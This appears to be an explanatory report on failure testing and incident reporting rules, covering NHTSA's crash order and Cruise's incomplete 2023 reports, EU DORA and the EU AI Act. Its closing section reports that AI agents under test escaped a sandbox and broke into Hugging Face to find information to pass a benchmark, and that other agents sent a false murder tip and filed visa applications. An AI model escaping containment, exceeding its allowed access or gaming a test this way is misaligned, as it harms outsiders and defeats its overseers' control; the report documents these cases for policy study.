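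The order distinguishes two kinds of technology. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions, as a robotaxi does. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human has to supervise it throughout. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash meets one of these thresholds:

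| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 calendar days | No report |
| Other crash with more than $1,000 of property damage | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other crash with less damage, if the company's vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

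The five days run from when the company has notice of the crash. An allegation counts as notice, so an unverified news story or customer complaint can start the period. Failing to report on time, fully or truthfully can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Earlier versions of NHTSA's crash-reporting order set shorter deadlines. Plant's *NHTSA orders crash reporting for vehicles equipped with ADAS* describes the 2021 deadlines, which gave companies one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update. NHTSA has since dropped the one-day report. It has also stopped requiring reports of the least serious damage-only crashes, because it says they rarely help its investigations.

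NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the agency will receive 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking about two hours' work. The agency rejected requests to add near misses because it thought reporting them would burden companies too much. It also declined to require independent verification, arguing that this would delay reports, which are valuable because they arrive while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, and investigates further when it sees a reason to. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that the amended order did little about companies that under-report.

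The agency also decided not to collect total mileage, so the reports alone cannot show which company is safer. A company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with 10 if its cars drive much further. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it is not meant for comparing companies.

The United States may add tests to its incident reporting just as the UN forum puts less weight on fixed tests. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of how automated vehicles behave, though its first step would only ask the public how to assess them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing behavioural requirements in response to mishaps.

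### What Cruise left out

Self-reporting works only if companies describe the worst part of what happened. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, did not do so in October 2023.

On the night of 2 October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after such an impact. It dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h, and she suffered serious injuries.

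The car's second movement was a safety response triggered by a wrong diagnosis. The car would have passed a failure-injection test that checked only whether it left the traffic lane after a collision. A useful test would have had to combine a collision with a person under the car.

The version of the order then in force required Cruise to send NHTSA a report within one day and an update at ten days. Both of Cruise's filings described the initial impact but left out the dragging, which Cruise staff already knew about. California's motor vehicle department concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars, and suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software.

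A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators, and reported that staff had tried to show them the full video over a bad internet connection. But in a 2024 deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted filing a false written report to influence a federal investigation.

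| Authority | Penalty in 2024 |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, plus extra reporting and a corrective plan |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company that had cost General Motors billions, and losing the permits did the company much more harm. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

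The current form might not prevent the same omission. Companies must update a field on how the vehicle moved before the crash, but none of the fields they must update covers how it moved afterwards. The dragging would still belong in the free-text narrative, where a regulator depends on the company's wording unless it asks for the video or the car's data.

### The four questions applied to automated driving

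| Question | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 185 | US standing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone make the system fail on purpose? | Yes, the authority simulates a fault in at least one unit | The assessment covers failures, but the manufacturer largely chooses the evidence | No |
| Which failures must a company report, to whom and how fast? | Critical incidents, to the approval authority, with no fixed number of days | Occurrences listed in an annex, to the authorities | Crashes above a threshold, to NHTSA, in five days or the next month |
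| Does a failure caused by a test count? | The reporting duty concerns cars in use, so a failed approval test belongs in the test record | Probably the same | Yes on public roads, no on a private track |
| What record must the company keep, and who checks it? | Failure analysis and in-car data, open to the authority | Safety case, audited management system and in-car data | Crash reports, which NHTSA follows up selectively |

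In the United States, whether a company must report a crash during a test depends on where the test takes place. The order covers prototypes, with or without a safety driver, and counts a test report as notice of a crash. If engineers freeze a radar signal on a public street and the car knocks down a cyclist, the company has five days to report it. The company does not have to report the test if the safety driver brakes in time, nor does it have to report any crash on a closed track. This gives companies a good reason to inject dangerous faults away from the public, but NHTSA may never learn what those tests found.

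## The EU's financial resilience law, where testing is compulsory

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their computer systems and report serious failures to their supervisors. Unlike UN Regulation 157 and NHTSA's crash order, DORA combines compulsory tests with fixed reporting deadlines. It covers AI systems in finance because they are information and communication technology (ICT), so a bank's fraud-detection model falls under the same rules as its payment software.

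### Which tests firms must run

| Test | Who must do it | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of all systems that support a critical or important function | All but the smallest firms | Every year |
| Tests of continuity and recovery plans | All firms except some small ones under simplified rules | Every year, and after substantive changes to critical systems |
| Threat-led penetration tests on live systems | Firms that supervisors select | Every three years, unless the supervisor changes the interval |

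A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. For most banks that would include card payments, and therefore the fraud model that approves each payment.

DORA's examples of yearly tests for critical systems include vulnerability scans, questionnaires, performance tests and scenario-based tests, but it does not name failure injection. A bank could switch off its fraud model as a scenario-based test, but it might also satisfy its supervisor with scans and a source code review. The testers must be independent but can be the bank's own staff, and the bank must have procedures for fixing the problems they find.

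The continuity tests come closer to failure injection. All but the smallest firms must include switchovers, in which engineers take the main system out of use and check whether the backup can carry the load. A yearly test is infrequent for a model that its supplier updates every month. A substantive change to a critical system also requires a new test, but the bank is the first to judge whether a new model version is a substantive change.

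AI agents tend to notice when a main system has stopped working. DORA also instructs the authorities that draft its detailed rules to cover scenarios in which the quality of a critical function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". A bank could test for this by giving its fraud model old data and checking whether anyone notices.

In a threat-led penetration test, specialists imitate attackers who pose a real threat to the firm. They attack the live systems behind several or all of the firm's critical functions, and the supervisor approves the scope. The largest banks must always hire outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff for two tests out of three, with the supervisor's approval. The European Commission modelled the detailed rules on TIBER-EU, a European framework for such tests.

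After the test, the firm sends the authority a summary of the findings, a repair plan and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation, which authorities in other EU countries can rely on. It confirms that the firm ran the test properly, not that the firm withstood the attack. Supervisors receive less information about the ordinary yearly tests. Central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns which securities, must hand over the results of their continuity tests, but other firms mostly supply information when a supervisor requests it.

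### The UK's "severe but plausible" scenarios

UK rules start from the service a customer receives. Banks and insurers must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the firm could allow without intolerable harm. They then test whether they could stay within it in a "severe but plausible" scenario. For example, a bank might set a limit of four hours for card payments and work through what would happen if it lost its fraud model on the busiest shopping day of the year.

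The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK firms treat their customers, tells firms to consider corrupted data as well as lost technology and unavailable suppliers. This makes wrong data harder to overlook than under DORA. But UK firms can run some of these tests on paper, and the rules require regular tests but set no yearly minimum. Firms might learn from a paper exercise that nobody has planned for losing a fraud model, but they can't learn from it whether the fallback software will start.

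### When a planned test causes an outage

DORA defines an ICT-related incident as one event or several connected ones that are "unplanned by the financial entity", weaken the security of the firm's systems, and harm its data or services. Security here includes keeping services available, so an incident does not need an attacker.

Suppose a bank with two million card customers tests what happens when its fraud model is unavailable. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, engineers switch the model off. A simpler, rule-based program should take over, but it crashes at 9:05 and the bank starts refusing online card payments. The engineers restore the model at 11:20. By then, 150,000 customers have been unable to pay for something.

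The bank planned to switch off the model but not to stop payments. The word "unplanned" is more naturally read to cover the crash of the fallback, as a separate event that harmed the bank's customers, than to exclude the whole episode because it began with a planned event. DORA's rules on penetration testing support this reading. They require firms to limit the risk that a test disrupts critical functions, so the legislators knew that tests can cause outages, yet they did not exempt tests from the reporting rules.

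German authorities have published definitions that leave the question open. *How does DORA define "ICT-related incident"?* (2025), from the financial supervisor BaFin, repeats the word "unplanned" without explaining it. The central bank's *Digital operational resilience Act (DORA)* shortens the definition to "an unplanned event". Lutter and Wellnitz, who work for a German compliance firm, offer a practical reading in *Schwerwiegende IKT-Vorfälle unter DORA* (2025). The first question in their flowchart for banks is whether an unexpected event occurred in the bank's IT operations. On that reading, the crash would probably count, although an engineer might object that the bank ran the test because it thought the fallback could fail.

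A cautious bank would therefore treat the outage as an incident. If the fallback had kept payments running, there would have been no incident, and the result would go only into the test record.

### From the outage to the final report

Firms have to report only major incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out how to identify them. The incident must first affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires authorisation. It is then major if an intruder gained access that could lead to data losses, or if it meets at least two of these thresholds:

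| Criterion | Main thresholds | The failed fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions | Yes, 150,000 clients |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a damaging loss of clients | Possibly |
| Duration and downtime | Incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical service is down for more than 2 hours | Yes, 2 hours 15 minutes |
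| Geographical spread | Impact in two or more EU countries | No, if all the customers are in one country |
| Data losses | Harm to data that damages the business or its compliance with regulatory requirements | Probably not |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses of more than €100,000 | Unknown at first |

The 150,000 customers are only 7.5% of the bank's total, but they exceed the absolute limit of 100,000, which the Commission set mainly for large firms. The incident becomes major at 11:05, when the outage passes two hours. If the engineers had restored the model at 10:45, the client threshold is the only one the outage would clearly have met, and the bank might have had nothing to report.

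The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, gives the deadlines for the three reports. If the bank classifies the incident as major at 11:10 and uses all the time it has, the dates are as follows:

| Report | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident | Tuesday, 15:10 |
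| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification | Friday, 15:10 |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | About a month later |

The reports go to the national supervisor, which passes the details to the EU authorities and, for banks, to the European Central Bank. If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also tell those customers without undue delay.

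The final report has to contain the root-cause analysis, even if the bank has not finished its repairs. Firms must also record their minor incidents and identify, document and address the root causes. The report form offers five broad categories of cause, none of them specific to AI: malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error and external event. A firm can choose more than one. The bank might select system failure because the fallback crashed, and process failure because nobody had tried to start it since its last update. *Final report on RTS and ITS on content, format, timelines and procedures*, the draft that set out the form, also includes fields for a more detailed classification and a written explanation.

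### A model that stays online but gives wrong answers

Suppose instead that the fraud model keeps running, but its feed of recently stolen cards stops updating, much as the pharmacy's stock count did. For nine days the model approves payments it should have blocked. Thieves take an average of €400 each from 400 customers, and the bank refunds €160,000.

The thresholds work fairly well in this case. The incident's nine days exceed the 24-hour threshold, and the bank has to count from when the feed stopped, if its logs show that, rather than from when somebody noticed. Refunds count as costs, so the incident also passes the €100,000 threshold. Passing those two thresholds makes it major, even though the service had no downtime and far fewer than 100,000 customers lost money.

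It is less certain that the frozen feed counts as an incident, because an incident has to compromise the security of the bank's systems. The Commission's regulation describes a loss of data integrity as a "non-authorised modification of data", and nobody modified anything here. The bank could still reasonably call it a loss of availability, since the current list was not reaching the model. The definition is much harder to apply when a model gives wrong answers while every component works as designed, for instance because thieves have changed their methods since its training.

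If the thieves had obtained the card details by phishing, a bank that did not want to report might also blame the losses on that and cite the European Banking Authority's *Classification of phishing-attacks as a reportable major ICT-related incident*. According to that official answer, phishing that targets customers in their private lives is not an incident if it does not affect the bank's own services. The argument is weak here because the bank's own fraud check had stopped working properly.

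Smaller errors can fall below the thresholds. Suppose a broken data feed makes a lending model wrongly reject a few hundred applicants over a week and costs the bank €60,000 in lost revenue and compensation. The error meets the duration threshold but not the cost threshold, so the bank may not have to report it. If the same fault returns within six months and costs another €60,000, the bank must add the two together, and the €120,000 total makes them one major incident. All but the smaller firms must check for repeats every month. This rule suits AI systems, which can make the same small mistake many times, but it applies only if someone recognises the common cause.

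Detection is the main weakness. The reporting deadlines do not start until the bank becomes aware of the incident. DORA requires firms to have ways of detecting anomalies and to test them regularly, but it does not explicitly require anyone to compare a model's answers with the correct ones. Customers will complain about stolen money, whereas a rejected borrower seldom knows that the model made a mistake. (A credit-scoring model may also fall under the EU AI Act, which has separate reporting rules.)

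### What supervisors have said about AI

BaFin published guidance on the ICT risks of AI on 18 December 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI* reports that it is aimed particularly at banks and larger insurers and pays special attention to outside suppliers. According to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), the guidance applies firms' existing DORA controls on governance, testing and suppliers to AI systems, particularly large language models. The article also mentions a case study of an AI assistant built on a language model. The guidance is not binding, but it makes it difficult for a German bank to argue that its chatbot falls outside its testing programme.

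In their June 2026 report on incidents, the European Supervisory Authorities mention AI only in connection with cybersecurity. They urge firms to maintain high standards to keep pace with "highly capable AI-driven tools", but do not discuss a firm's own AI models as a source of incidents.

### Outside model suppliers

A bank that buys its model from an outside supplier remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. Its contract must oblige the supplier to help during an incident, either free of charge or at a price set in advance. If the model supports a critical function, the contract must also:

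- set precise performance targets;
- require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the agreed service;
- require the supplier to test its own contingency plans and take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests;
- let the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier;
- provide a transition period if the bank leaves.

Whether the supplier must tell the bank about wrong answers depends largely on the performance targets in the contract. If the only target is that the model replies within two seconds, an update that makes it miss more fraud breaks no target, and the supplier may have no duty to mention it. The bank would also need a target for missed fraud, measured on its own payments.

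The bank also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier. Replacing one AI model with another is harder to test than switching to an identical backup server, because the new model may make different decisions. As well as checking that the new connection works, a useful test would compare how many fraudulent payments each model stops and how many honest customers it turns away.

A small bank may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI developer. DORA partly addresses this by letting the European Supervisory Authorities designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, through which many firms obtain AI models, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

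### The first year of reports

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. The count excludes about 15% of notified incidents because their final reports had not arrived by February 2026. Banks accounted for more than 60% of the total. About half of the incidents had a system failure as a root cause, 29% began with a failure at a supplier or another outside firm, and only 10% involved cybersecurity. The authorities did not publish separate figures for AI systems or for incidents that began with a test.

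One event can produce many reports, since each affected firm files its own. On 27 February 2025 a storage component failed at TARGET, the system through which European banks settle payments, and the main payment service was down for about ten hours. Nobody had previously seen that hardware fault in a similar system, so no test team could have copied it from experience. The operators recovered by switching to a second site and checking the data before they resumed. Switchover tests are valuable because they exercise much the same recovery whatever broke the main site.

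Nearly 60% of the incidents affected no clients or fewer than 1,000. The authorities suggest that this is because firms detected problems early and contained them. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026), a reply from a lobby group for large banks, argues that the thresholds are only loosely tied to actual harm. It gives the example of a system that is down for more than two hours over a weekend without affecting any client. The published figures are consistent with both explanations. AFME weakens its case about the burden by quoting 0.18 reports per firm as a monthly average, when that figure covers the whole year.

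AFME wants the EU to stop using downtime and economic impact to decide whether an incident is major, and to collect that information in later reports instead. Costs are indeed hard to estimate in the first hours. In almost 40% of the 2025 incidents, the firm reported no costs, and in another 15% it left the field blank. But under AFME's proposal, the bank might not have to report either of its fraud-model failures. The failed test would clearly meet only the client threshold, and the frozen feed would meet at most the duration threshold.

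## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires resilience more directly than DORA does but prescribes fewer tests. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems must make them resilient to faults, test them and report serious incidents. They largely choose the tests themselves, and no article requires them to inject faults. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties until December 2027 or later.

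An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control or the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Cars are mostly regulated under their own laws instead, and so is machinery since the 2026 amendments.

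The hospital pharmacy's ordering agent probably fits neither description, although its failure could hurt patients. Annex III does list systems that rank emergency patients by urgency, so the examples below use one. The company that puts it on the market is its provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer.

### Which dates now apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules were due to start. The main dates are now as follows:

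| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's remaining rules start to apply, including those on transparency |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will relax for products that other EU laws already cover equally well |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for Annex III systems start to apply |
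| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for Annex I systems start to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

A system already on the market before its start date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The provider can even go on selling new copies of it. A private clinic that buys the triage system in November 2027 could therefore run the same version for years without the Act's resilience duty ever applying. (The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, but the amended law prevails.)

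The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives. The amendments didn't postpone it, because they covered only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and Article 73 is in another chapter. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, which doesn't apply until December 2027, so Article 73 probably binds almost nobody until then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* supports this reading, since it doesn't include the high-risk rules among those that authorities began to enforce in August 2026.

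The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025 but still appears to be a draft. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

### A duty to be resilient, without a prescribed test

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". These may arise within the system or its surroundings, particularly through its interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which can include redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. A fail-safe plan makes the system stop safely when something goes wrong.

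The word "inconsistencies" is broad enough to cover a triage system that receives yesterday's blood results, but the suggested remedies suit a different kind of fault. A backup server takes over when the main one fails. If both read the same feed and it has stopped updating, both will rank the patient wrongly. A fail-safe plan helps only if the system detects that the data is old, which AI agents often fail to do.

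Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system before it goes on sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Suppose the triage provider decides that the system must rank at least 98% of critically ill patients as urgent. It runs the system on 5,000 past cases with complete, current data, and the system scores 98.6%. That would be a proper test under Article 9, but it wouldn't show how the system behaves when its data feed freezes. The provider could test that by replaying 500 of the cases with day-old blood results and counting how often the system ranks a patient too low without a warning.

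The Act arguably requires failure injection implicitly. Article 9 requires providers to use testing to ensure that a system meets the Act's other requirements, which include resilience to faults. A provider that has never exposed its system to a fault would struggle to show that the system is as resilient as possible. But the provider could offer a design analysis, a spare server and a written emergency plan instead, and the Act does not rank these kinds of evidence. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, failure injection is a sensible way to comply but not a clear legal duty.

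### Signed test reports and six months of logs

The Act sets stricter requirements for documenting tests than for the tests themselves. Under Annex IV, the provider's technical documentation must describe the test procedures, data and metrics. It must also contain the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Reports of failed tests must therefore be included. The people who sign can be the provider's own employees.

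Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design. How much detail their documentation includes about tests will depend on that form.

Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to read the technical documentation before the system goes on sale, though authorities can ask for it later. Some biometric systems and many Annex I products need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. If a notified body finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory, it can demand more tests or run its own, so it could require fault injection.

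High-risk systems must also log events automatically while they operate. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Test reports must be kept for ten years. If a patient's lawyer asks in November about a triage decision made in March, the log of which blood results the system received may already have been deleted, even though the signed test reports still exist.

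Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after the sale and throughout its life. This could expose silent failures. For example, comparing a sample of the system's rankings with the patients' eventual diagnoses would reveal a problem even if no component had reported an error. The amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for these plans. It will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template three months before the Annex III rules start.

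Providers often depend on someone else's model, and the amended Article 25 helps them test it. If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the company technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that supply models, tools or other components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access they will give. The triage provider could use such an agreement to obtain a test version of the blood-results feed that it can freeze.

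### Standards still in preparation

European standards could specify which faults to inject. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have been drafting standards for the Act that cover risk management, accuracy and robustness.

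These standards are late, and the European Union gives the delay as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in Regulation 2026/1744. For now, a provider has no officially recognised list of faults and no agreed pass mark, and it must make its own case that its tests were adequate.

Even a finished standard would be voluntary. If it called for injected faults, a provider could use another method but would lose the presumption of conformity and have to prove that the alternative worked as well. The Commission can also adopt common specifications, which have a similar legal effect, and it must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15.

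A system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. This covers only part of Article 15 and does not show that the system can cope with accidental faults such as a frozen feed.

### What makes an incident serious

Under the Act, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets each of them:

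| Harm | Reading in the draft | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Not defined further | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | Includes injuries that put a person in hospital or prolong a stay | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For example, damage that requires rebuilding, or permanent loss of essential records | 2 days |
| Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale | 15 days |
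| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that prevents its intended use and exceeds 5% of the purchase price | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. In the Commission's view, the infringement must also be a serious incident. These limits are maximums. The provider must report immediately once it establishes that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it may send an incomplete report first.

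The definition excludes near misses, because the event must lead to harm. It also excludes many recoverable failures. If an AI system blacked out a city for ten hours before engineers restored power, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible. The provider would not have to report it unless someone died or one of the other harms occurred. Authorities would therefore miss many of the cases that show how well recovery works.

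The Commission's draft guidance defines causation broadly. A malfunction causes harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even when a person made the final decision. In one example, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and a lender then refuses the loan. One refused loan would not meet the draft's requirement that a breach of fundamental rights be large in scale, so the final guidance needs to clarify whether the example describes a reportable event or only illustrates indirect causation.

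### A patient wrongly ranked as low risk

In another of the draft's examples, an AI system classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The details and dates below are invented and assume that the triage system is not legally a medical device.

A patient's blood test on Sunday 5 March 2028 is normal. A second test on Monday shows signs of a dangerous infection, but the feed from the laboratory has frozen, so the system uses Sunday's result and ranks the patient as low risk. The doctor sends him home. An ambulance brings him back that night, and he spends nine days in hospital. Staff discover the frozen feed on Tuesday 7 March.

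The provider has to work through four points:

1. **Was there an incident or malfunction?** Yes, because the draft lists misclassification as an example.
2. **Was the harm serious?** Yes, because the patient needed a hospital stay for a worsening infection.
3. **Did the system cause it?** Probably, if the doctor would have recognised the infection had the system ranked the patient correctly. If the doctor never looked at the ranking, the answer would be no.
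4. **Was the hospital using the system as intended, or misusing it in a foreseeable way?** It was. The draft excludes harm from unexpected errors by users, so the provider might argue that the doctor should have checked the laboratory's own records. That argument is weak, because the purpose of a triage system is to guide such decisions.

The hospital must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours, so by Wednesday. The provider must then report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred by 22 March at the latest. If the patient had died, the deadline would be 17 March. Both dates count from Tuesday, when the hospital learned of the incident. The draft's main summary of the deadlines mentions only the provider's awareness, which would allow one more day, but Article 73 also refers to the deployer's awareness "where applicable", so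 a cautious provider would use the earlier date.

The authority must act within seven days of receiving the report, and national authorities must notify the Commission immediately. Meanwhile, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider could hardly choose the right correction without a root-cause analysis, although Article 73 does not use that term.

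Before informing the authorities, the provider may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives software updates, changed settings and modified log files as examples of such alterations. The triage provider needs to unfreeze the feed quickly because other patients are at risk, but restarting it might erase the evidence. In practice, the provider can save the logs and the current state, send the authority a short first notice, and then make the repair.

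The provider could also use failure injection in this investigation, by giving a copy of the system Sunday's blood result and checking whether it produces the same ranking. Using a copy leaves the original untouched. If the copy ranks the patient as low risk with the old result and urgent with the new one, the frozen feed very probably caused the wrong ranking.

### Harm during a test

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If the provider freezes the data feed in a simulated emergency department, it puts the result in the test record but has nothing to report, however badly the system performs.

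Article 60 governs testing high-risk systems on real people before the systems are sold. The provider needs an approved plan, qualified staff to oversee the test and, in most cases, participants' informed consent. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for the same length of time. Staff must be able to disregard or reverse the system's decisions. For example, if the provider freezes the data feed to a system that ranks patients, a nurse could rank every patient independently, and the hospital would follow the nurse's ranking.

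If a patient still comes to serious harm, the provider must report it under Article 73. The provider must also reduce the danger immediately. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. The Commission treats the Act's measures to support innovation, including Article 60, as applying from August 2026, so Article 73 may first have practical effect in these tests.

A provider would have a weaker case under the Act than under DORA for claiming that harm from an injected fault isn't an incident, because the Act also covers malfunctions. The draft defines a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended, whether or not someone planned the cause. The draft does describe an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but as with the bank that switched off its fraud model, the company planned only the fault, not the harm.

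Real-world tests of cars and machinery follow a new Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow them under the Act. A country that allows them must apply the same duty to report serious incidents, but it need not require that staff be able to reverse the system's decisions, probably because physical harm such as a crash can't be undone.

A laboratory test that unexpectedly harms outsiders fits neither category well. It happens before sale, so the exemption seems to apply, but nobody planned it as a real-world test or obtained anyone's consent. The draft does not discuss this case.

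### One failure, several reports

The triage system would probably be a medical device, because EU law treats most software that guides diagnosis or treatment as one. If so, Article 73 requires a report only if the incident breaches duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider would report the patient's injury under the medical device rules, which also set deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. The draft's medical examples help explain causation, but providers would report many of the events they describe to a different authority.

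Other EU laws may require reports about the same event:

| Law | Who reports | Usual deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the cybersecurity directive | Operators of essential and important services, including many hospitals | 24 hours |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operators that a government has designated as critical | 24 hours |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The body responsible for the personal data | 72 hours |
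| DORA | Financial firms | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major |

To reduce duplication, Article 73 limits reports about Annex III systems to breaches of fundamental rights if the provider already has equivalent reporting duties. The European Commission applies this limit to whole sectors, including AI systems used to run electricity or water networks, because NIS2 and the critical entities directive cover those sectors. But those directives mainly bind the network operator, while Article 73 refers to duties on the provider. A software company that sells the system to a grid operator may have no equivalent duty. The Commission's reading would also mean that the two-day reporting deadline for critical infrastructure seldom applies to the systems for which it seems most relevant.

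Some failures could go unreported under both DORA and the AI Act. If the bank built the lending model itself, this could happen with wrongful rejections that cost it too little to report under DORA. The draft treats DORA's reporting duties as equivalent to the AI Act's, so the AI Act would require a report only if the rejections breached fundamental rights on a large scale, for instance by excluding people from certain neighbourhoods. Random errors might not meet that condition.

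The amendments also direct some reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. This usually applies when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or when a high-risk system is built into a very large online platform. A start-up that builds a similar product on someone else's model reports to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The AI Office passes the reports it receives to the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the incident occurred.

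Penalties also differ between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. The Act also sets this fine for a list of breaches handled by national authorities, but Article 73 is not on that list, so the penalty for failing to report to them depends on national law.

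The Commission has separately proposed a single entry point where companies could submit the incident reports that several EU laws require. According to White & Case (2026), it would cover GDPR, the critical entities directive and DORA, among others. Hickman, a lawyer the firm quotes, expects it to have little effect because many businesses would still have to file some reports elsewhere, and authorities in different countries could still pursue a company over the same facts. The July 2026 amendments did not create a single entry point for Article 73 reports.

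## The Hugging Face breach and other tests that caused real incidents

The AI Act does not clearly cover laboratory tests that unexpectedly harm outsiders, as several did in 2026. The most serious case was in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. During planned tests or training runs, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also unexpectedly filled a German wiki with messages, filed visa applications with the US government and sent a false murder tip to the police.

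### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see what the models were capable of, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that its products use to block dangerous cyber activity. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got around the sandbox's controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them pass the test.

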